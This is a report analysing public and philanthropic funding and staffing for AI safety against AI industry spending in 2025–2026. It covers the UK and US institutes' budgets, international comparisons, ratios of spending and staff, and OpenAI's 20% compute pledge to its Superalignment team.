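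The £120 million was part of a package of around £600 million. The amounts that Reuters lists add up to slightly more.

| Purpose | Millions of pounds | Share of listed total |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats | 165 | 27% |
| Industry, including robotics, chip design and government contracts | 138 | 22% |
| Cyber defence | 130 | 21% |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 19% |
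| Regional AI projects and a prize for solving public policy problems | 45 | 7% |
| Research on the economic effects of AI | 23 | 4% |
| Total | 621 | 100% |

A headline about £600 million for "AI security" overstates the new money for the institute fivefold. A broader count of spending on threats that AI makes worse could reasonably include biosecurity, since people might use AI to design pathogens and better detection would limit the damage. That brings the total to £285 million, and adding cyber defence brings it to £415 million. These larger totals are poor measures of how much safety research Britain supports, because a laboratory that detects pathogens would be just as useful in a natural epidemic, and Britain would need to protect its power grid from hackers even if AI had never been invented.

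OpenAI and Anthropic also offered the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits are best left out of any funding total because they aren't cash and may cost the companies much less than their face value to provide.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams. That is at least twice the 50 full-time equivalents in McAleese's 2025 list. Some of the difference may come from hiring since then, and some from engineers whom McAleese would not have counted as safety researchers. The £66 million doesn't include the institute's priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

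### The United States

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had much less money. It is the part of NIST that tests the most advanced AI models. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In the same year, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI overall, Federal Budget IQ reports.

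The president's 2027 request would give CAISI $27 million, which NIST describes as an existing base of $11 million plus an increase of $16 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented by two NIST officials in June, instead shows CAISI growing from $11 million to $28 million. The difference is probably due to inflation. NIST's whole AI budget would rise by $17.0 million from its 2026 level, with $16.1 million for new activity and $0.9 million to cover higher costs, and the update seems to credit CAISI with the full $17 million. The $27 million figure is the better one to quote.

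CAISI's increase is the only one in the entire NIST request. The administration wanted to cut quantum research by 32%, biotechnology by 35% and the laboratory budget as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI's share of that budget would therefore rise for two reasons:

share in 2026 = 11 / 843.9 ≈ 1.3%

share in 2027 = 27 / 729.2 ≈ 3.7%

The share would nearly triple, mostly because CAISI would grow and partly because of the cuts around it. The administration evidently values this small centre, whatever it calls the work, since it would spare the centre while cutting almost everything else.

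The requested increase would create 34 posts, including five for scientists who evaluate AI and two for specialists in offensive hacking. NIST counts these as 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because it assumes the posts will be empty a quarter of the time. Pay and benefits would take $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase, and the rest would go to expenses such as research contracts, equipment and outside services. NIST would measure success by the number of published reports on tests of frontier models. It expects eight in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

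In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits later Congresses to appropriate the money. The amount is less than the president requested for 2027. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needs. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure.

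In an April 2026 letter to House members who oversee appropriations, 26 organisations asked Congress to increase the 2026 funding levels for both NIST's AI work and CAISI. The signatories included universities, the software company Workday and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

By mid-November Congress still hadn't settled the 2027 budget. The House proposed $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, close to the president's figure, but rejected his cuts to manufacturing programmes. Senate appropriators published their bills on 12 November (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Their summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans), lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but no separate amount for CAISI. The fiscal year had begun on 1 October under a stopgap law, which expires on 11 December according to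 *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (Stand Up for Science Foundation). Stopgap laws normally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so CAISI was probably still running on about $10 million a year.

### Comparing countries

Official figures for other countries cover very different things. In its 2024 budget, Canada promised its safety institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. Singapore put S$50 million into a university research centre on digital trust in 2022, and made that centre its safety institute two years later.

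| Institute | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | Each year | Current budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Not stated by Reuters | Announced October 2026 |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | 2026 | Appropriated |
| US CAISI | $27 million | 2027 | Requested |
| US CAISI | $20 million a year | 2027–2032 | Authorisation, in a House bill |
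| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Promised in the 2024 budget |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Promised before it became the safety institute |

Britain's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate Reuters used in October. That is nearly nine times CAISI's 2026 appropriation and more than three times the 2027 request. It is also more than the funding for NIST's entire AI programme, which had the equivalent of 82 full-time staff in 2026. Differences in accounting can't explain a gap this large. Still, $88 million is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026.

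Adding up the figures in the table would produce a meaningless total because they differ in currency, year and what they cover. Japan placed its institute inside an existing information technology agency, so the extra cost is hard to separate from what the agency would have spent anyway. The European Union's AI Office is even harder to compare. When the European Commission set it up in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, more than most safety institutes have, but they also enforce the EU's AI law and promote the use of AI in industry. Counting all of them as safety staff would overstate how many people work on safety.

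### Research grants

Governments also pay for safety research outside their own institutes. The largest programme specifically for alignment is probably the Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million and later grew to over £27 million. Only part of the increase is public money, since companies and foundations also contribute. The institute still gives its total for grants as over £15 million, which may be out of date or may exclude some partner contributions.

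Schmidt Sciences helps fund the Alignment Project, so anyone who adds the project's £27 million to a list of private donations could count Schmidt Sciences' contribution twice. The same money could be counted a third time if a university reports its grant from the project as its own safety spending.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a $20 million programme on "safe learning-enabled systems" in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The programme is still some evidence that AI safety is becoming mainstream, because NSF's reviewers chose the projects, and a professor who would never apply to a safety organisation might well apply to NSF.

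Ordinary science grants probably support far more safety research, in the broad sense, than these special programmes, though no budget line records it. Changes in general science funding could matter more than anything that happens to CAISI. The House wants to cut NSF's budget by 20%, while the Senate proposes a modest increase, to $8.8 billion, according to McKenzie and the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans. The House's cut would be about $1.7 billion, roughly 60 times the president's request for CAISI. If even 2% of the cut came out of safety research funding, the loss would exceed that request.

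Other public spending is justified on safety grounds but supports AI in general. The committee that approved the CAISI bill also voted 29–0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource gives researchers and students access to computing power and data, which Obernolte said they need to develop "safe and trustworthy AI". Some of them will use it for safety research, but most will presumably use it for other research they already planned to do.

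### From "safety" to "security"

Both original institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and Obernolte's bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The two governments gave different reasons for renaming their institutes. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but the new name reflected its focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and other crimes. The government added that the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

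In Britain, the main objection was to what the institute would leave out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, was concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias. This is a real loss for anyone who holds the broad view of AI safety, but it makes little difference when measuring work on AI safety in the narrow sense. The AI Security Institute's £66 million still funds much the same work as before, since its listed research areas include alignment, control, autonomy, cyber misuse and safeguards, as well as two broader subjects, AI's influence on people and society's resilience.

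The American case is less clear. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. Two are about promoting AI adoption, at home and abroad, and one is about tracking competition with China. The other two are about secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Loss of control isn't on the list, so a centre could cover all five areas without studying whether a model would resist being switched off.

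The 2027 request is closer to the old purpose. Of the $16 million increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models for weaknesses and threats to national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Preventing catastrophic misuse is part of AI safety in the narrow sense, whatever it is called. The other $5 million is for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", which is much harder to classify. Without that $5 million, the budget would still double, from $11 million to $22 million. But some of the testing would assess how capable Chinese models are, and the budget doesn't separate capability tests done for competition from those done for safety, which can look the same.

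Organisations outside government have also changed their vocabulary. In their April letter, the 26 organisations argued for CAISI by citing innovation, competitiveness and public trust. They wrote of "safeguarding the public from harm", but the word "safety" appears only in one signatory's name. They were writing to a Republican House about a Republican administration's priorities, and chose their words to suit that audience.

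Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, so a search of national budgets for "AI safety institute" would wrongly suggest that both had closed. Tracking the organisations under their new names is more accurate, but it can miss a change of purpose if the budget stays steady. The most reliable check would be to sort each institute's published tests by subject every year. NIST already plans to count CAISI's reports, and would only need to record how many deal with misuse, loss of control or the progress of Chinese competitors.

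## Safety money and staff beside the AI industry

Philanthropists expect to commit about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, and the British government has promised its institute a large increase. AI companies are also spending far more, so whether safety's share of the money rose depends on which measure of industry spending is used. Investment in AI companies, data centre construction and research at the leading laboratories are growing at different rates, and the largest of the three is more than thirty times the smallest.

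### What the AI industry spends

Private investment is the money that venture capital firms and other private investors put into AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide total at $104 billion in 2023, $151 billion in 2024 and $345 billion in 2025. This is a poor measure of what companies spend in a given year, because they can save the money. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Private investment also excludes what Google and Meta spend on AI from their own profits.

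Capital spending is money for assets that last several years, such as buildings and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to get $720–740 billion for 2026. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which was therefore about $250 billion.

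For 2025, two rough methods give similar answers. Four quarters like the third (about $114 billion) would come to $457 billion, and steady growth from 2024 to 2026 would give

√(250 × 730) ≈ $427 billion

The calculations below use $430 billion. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports that the data company FactSet put the 2026 total for the largest cloud companies near $800 billion because it included finance leases and customers' prepayments.

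Research spending is the industry figure most comparable to safety grants, and the hardest to find. Most estimates cover only computing, mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a chart in Stanford HAI's report, OpenAI spent $8.3 billion in 2025 on computing for research and $8 billion on running its models for users, while Anthropic spent $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion respectively. These numbers come largely from press reports. Epoch AI took the Anthropic figures from projections the company made in December 2025, and calls its own breakdown "somewhat speculative".

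Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and that only a tenth of this went on final training runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research.

For 2026, only the companies' total computing costs are available. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget (Epoch AI). Anthropic's costs were $8.945 billion in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*). If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic will spend about $29 billion in the year.

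All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies | 104 | 151 | 345 | – |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | – | about 250 | about 430 | 720–740 |
| OpenAI, all computing | – | – | 16.3 | about 50 |
| OpenAI, research computing | – | about 5 | 8.3 | – |
| Anthropic, all computing | – | – | 6.8 | about 29 |
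| Anthropic, research computing | – | – | 4.1 | – |

Adding the rows together would count the same money several times. An investor's dollar can go to OpenAI, which pays it to Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft can then spend it on another data centre.

### Safety's share of the money

For safety, the calculation uses the philanthropic totals derived from Manifund's list, which are $566 million for 2025 and between $1,576 million (the cautious figure) and $1,852 million (the full list) for 2026. Against capital spending, safety's share rises:

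share in 2025 = 0.566 / 430 ≈ 0.13%

share in 2026 = 1.576 / 730 ≈ 0.22%, or 0.25% with the full list

Safety giving grew faster than the four companies' capital spending, despite the uncertainty about how much they spent in 2025. Even if they spent $400 billion that year, their spending grew 1.8-fold in 2026, while safety giving grew at least 2.8-fold.

How safety giving compares with research spending depends on how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing in 2026. In 2025, research took 51% of OpenAI's computing and 60% of Anthropic's. If those shares held in 2026, the two companies' spending on research computing grew from $12.4 billion to about $43 billion, and safety giving fell from 4.6% of that spending to between 3.7% and 4.3%.

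Those proportions may well have changed. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and serving so many more customers takes a lot of computing. Research took 54% of the two companies' combined computing in 2025. If it took less than about 44% in 2026, safety's share rose even on the cautious total. The companies' revenue isn't enough to show whether research's share fell that far. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue in 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 its entire computing bill, including research, was 48 cents per dollar. Serving must have become much cheaper relative to revenue, which could have left plenty for research.

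| Safety giving as a share of | 2025 | 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four companies | 0.13% | 0.22–0.25% | Rises |
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic, if research keeps its 2025 proportion of computing | 4.6% | 3.7–4.3% | Falls |
| The same, if that proportion drops by a third | 4.6% | 5.5–6.5% | Rises |

The levels in the lower two rows are too high because the industry figures leave out researchers' pay and the research of Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer, while the safety money covers salaries and policy work as well as computing. The direction of change is more informative than the level if the missing companies grew at a similar rate.

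Adding the roughly $100 million a year that the British and American safety institutes receive does not change either main result, and neither does allowing for grants that last several years. If the four funders with figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026 paid half of each year's commitments that year and half the next year, their payments would grow about 2.5-fold, from $346 million in 2025 to $859 million in 2026. That is faster than capital spending (1.7-fold) and slower than research computing (3.5-fold, if research kept its proportion).

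Most of safety funding's gain relative to capital spending came in 2026. Between 2024 and 2025 the same four funders increased their commitments 1.8-fold, about as fast as capital spending grew and slightly faster than OpenAI's research computing. Private investment grew almost 2.3-fold, so safety funding fell relative to it in 2025. That ratio will fall again in 2026 if private investment exceeds roughly $960 billion. Such a total would be hard to reach, but Anthropic alone took in $110.8 billion from financing in the first half of the year.

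Safety donors already give substantial sums compared with what smaller AI developers spend. According to Epoch AI's data, drawn from the share-sale documents of two Chinese companies, MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million in the first six. At those rates, the two would together spend about $555 million a year, almost exactly what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

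### Why data-centre spending is a poor match

Much capital spending is unrelated to AI research. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $51.1 billion on its cloud business, and some of that cloud capacity runs ordinary websites and databases. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together did not use most of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used only 10–15% of it, including what it needed to answer users' questions.

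The time periods differ as well. Google told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which typically last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If a company spreads the cost evenly over each asset's life L, then

yearly cost per dollar = 0.65/6 + 0.35/L

This comes to 12 cents if the buildings last 40 years and 16 cents if they last seven. If the other three companies bought a similar mix, their combined $730 billion for 2026 would add about $85–115 billion a year to their costs. A safety organisation usually spends a grant within two or three years and then needs another. Comparing one year's grants with one year's capital spending therefore makes safety look smaller than comparing running costs would.

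Safety researchers will also use some of the new chips. A team at Google that looks for hidden goals in a model uses the same data centres as the team that trained it, so not all spending on equipment should count as spending on capabilities.

Capital spending, such as on data centres, is still a useful measure of large companies' priorities. Companies publish it every quarter, whereas most figures for research come from leaks. It also affects how powerful the next models will be and how widely people will use them, and safety researchers have to keep up with both however the money is split between research and products. Fitzgerald notes that the four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, so the spending reflects a real choice. However, working out what share of research money goes to safety requires a figure for total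 research spending.

### Comparing staff

A commenter on McAleese's headcount of safety staff set its growth rate of 21% a year against an estimated 30–40% for capabilities work. The evidence was that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. Converted to annual rates, these are

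- OpenAI: 10^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 78%
- a company that tripled in four years: 3^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 32%
- papers: 2^(1/2) − 1 ≈ 41%

The estimate of 30–40% is much closer to the growth rates for the other companies and for papers than to OpenAI's, which is the most striking figure in the comment but clearly not the basis for the estimate. The rate for papers is itself doubtful, because ETO's counts imply that AI articles grew by only about 17% a year from 2017 to 2022, and accepted papers at the three leading machine learning conferences grew by about 24% a year from 2019 to 2026.

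Growth in total headcount also overstates the growth of capabilities research. Anthropic went from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300 two years later, and Fortune reports that it was hiring large numbers of salespeople, customer support engineers and marketing staff. OpenAI presumably added more of these roles too, since it had no ChatGPT to sell in 2021.

OpenAI's staff grew tenfold over four years. If the number of researchers there grew by no more than 21% a year, or 2.1 times in total, their share of employees must have fallen by almost four-fifths, for example from 80% to 17%. That seems too large a fall for a company that was still expanding its research. But the safety field may have grown faster than 21% a year. McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 imply 40% a year, and if OpenAI's researchers grew at that rate, their share would have fallen only from 80% to 31%,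 for example, which is quite possible.

The count of safety staff probably leaves out many who work at AI companies. McAleese's list implies that technical safety staff are only 0.5% of OpenAI's employees and 1.7% of Anthropic's. If the true share were 5% at both, they would have 265 safety staff together, and the field's 2025 total would be about a fifth higher. The field's growth rate would also be higher if company safety teams grew as fast as the companies. The commenter was probably right that OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than the safety organisations, but these numbers are not enough to establish that capabilities researchers increased faster than safety researchers.

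The best figure for comparing safety staff with the AI workforce as a whole comes from CSET, which estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. CSET trained a classifier on job descriptions to find people who design, train, adapt or deploy such systems, then applied the definition to a large set of employee profiles. Earlier counts were much higher because they also included people who only use AI tools at work or whose jobs AI might change.

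McAleese's estimate of 1,100 full-time equivalents is 0.2% of CSET's total of 519,000 developers, and the highest recent estimate of the field's size, 3,000, is 0.6%. Both percentages are too high for AI safety in the narrow sense, because they compare safety staff worldwide with developers in America alone. They are far too low for the broad sense, since many of the 519,000 must spend part of their time making systems more reliable or less biased, and nobody counts them as safety staff.

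CSET's estimate is for a single date, so it can't show whether the share is rising. Its count of job advertisements suggests that demand for developers has grown a great deal. Employers posted 331,445 of these advertisements in 2025, about a fifth of all those posted since 2010. But one job can have several advertisements, some advertisements never lead to a hire, and others are for replacing people who left.

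### What companies disclose

AI companies publish a lot of safety research but very little about what it costs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must weigh shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular safety budget, and the company's total for computing and infrastructure doesn't show how much went to safety.

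Some readers took Anthropic's S-1 filing as a sign of the company's priorities. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing's emphasis is weak evidence of how much Anthropic spends on safety, since a company selling shares has an obvious reason not to dwell on costs that bring in no revenue.

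Safety staff numbers mostly become public when something goes wrong. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people, had about 25 members when the company disbanded it in May 2024, after team leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Fortune (2024) later named eight more researchers who had left, including John Schulman, a company co-founder. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups, where some may have continued similar work. Recording the team's closure as a loss of 25 safety staff might therefore greatly overstate how much safety work was lost.

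### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about internal safety resources when it set up the Superalignment team in July 2023. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem the team was set up to solve. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured by that month, but people often leave out this limit. In 2024, American senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety, which would be a far larger promise.

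Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* makes it possible to see how much larger. It puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, measured by the electricity the equipment can draw. If the 2023 figure is close to what OpenAI had secured in July, the pledge covered

0.2 × 20% = 0.04 gigawatts

The pledge equaled 7% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 and 2% at the end of 2025. It would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Both percentages would be lower if capacity were measured in calculations instead of electricity, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity.

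Even the smaller promise was vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Half a dozen of Kahn's anonymous sources said the team never received anything close to 20%, however that figure was interpreted. Its computing power came from OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the shortage existed from the team's start or worsened after Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that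 the team had received 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

OpenAI told the senators that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the company, and that the company was still keeping it. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said many teams would contribute. But it also said the computing power was for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. If a company counts filters against insulting chatbot replies as safety work, it could reach 20% without doing any of the research the announcement described.

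The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet literally broken its promise, but it has published no accounts that would let anyone check whether it is keeping it. Evidence from Kahn and the New Yorker suggests that OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team the resources its announcement had led people to expect. Nobody outside the company knows how much other teams used.

### How company spending could reverse the result

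The pledge also gives a sense of how much money the public totals might be missing, since a company can set aside computing power for safety without disclosing it. OpenAI's capacity averaged about 1.25 gigawatts during 2025, so 0.04 gigawatts was about 3% of it. At the company's average cost, that share would be worth roughly $500 million, nearly as much as all the philanthropic giving on Manifund's list for that year, though the real cost would be lower because older chips are cheaper.

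Let *p* be philanthropic giving, *r* the companies' research computing and *x* the fraction of that computing that they use for safety. Then

safety's share of research spending = (p + xr) / r = p/r + x

Using the cautious total, and assuming research's share of computing stayed the same, *p/r* fell by about 0.9 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. If the companies raised *x* by one percentage point, safety's share rose instead of falling. The table shows the results for some hypothetical values of *x*.

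| Safety's part of research computing in 2025 and 2026 | Share of research spending | Share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, then 5% | 9.6%, then 8.7% (falls) | 0.28%, then 0.51% (rises) |
| 5%, then 7% | 9.6%, then 10.7% (rises) | 0.28%, then 0.63% (rises) |
| 10%, then 3% | 14.6%, then 6.7% (falls) | 0.42%, then 0.39% (falls) |

In the last row, even the rise relative to capital spending disappears. Nothing published rules out any of the three. Researchers' pay, which the table leaves out, adds uncertainty. McAleese's estimate that companies spent about $32 million on their own safety teams in 2023 has the opposite problem. It multiplies staff by their likely cost, so it may miss most of the computing.

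Publishing *x* would help only if companies also said what they had counted. If one company counts training its chatbot to follow instructions as safety spending and another doesn't, the first could report several times as much for the same effort.

### Ratios between AI and safety

Ratios such as "a thousand to one" are easy to remember and to reuse for a different year or denominator. A ratio above 1,000 to 1 was defensible for 2023. Private investment was $104 billion and the main funds on McAleese's list gave about $80 million, so the ratio was about 1,300 to 1. Adding the $65 million that McAleese estimated from other sources lowers it to about 720 to 1.

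| Comparison | Year | Ratio to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment to philanthropic safety giving | 2025 | 610 to 1 |
| Capital spending to philanthropic safety giving | 2025 | 760 to 1 |
| Capital spending to philanthropic safety giving | 2026 | 390–460 to 1 |
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic to philanthropic safety giving | 2025 | 22 to 1 |
| The same, if research keeps its proportion of computing | 2026 | 23–27 to 1 |
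| American AI developers to safety staff worldwide | 2025–2026 | 170–470 to 1 |

The claim that AI companies spend a thousand times as much as safety donors is therefore out of date for investment and data centres, and it was never right for research alone. The 22 to 1 ratio is too low for all AI research because it covers only two companies' computing. But including their rivals would have to increase the research total more than fortyfold for the ratio to reach 1,000 to 1.

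The staff ratio is right to within an order of magnitude if "safety staff" means people working mainly on AI safety in the narrow sense. It doesn't show that hundreds of people are making AI more powerful for every one making it safe, because many of the half a million developers in CSET's figure adapt existing models for banks, hospitals and shops, and have little influence on the capabilities of the most advanced systems. A more useful ratio would compare capabilities and safety researchers inside the leading laboratories, but only the laboratories have the numbers to calculate it.
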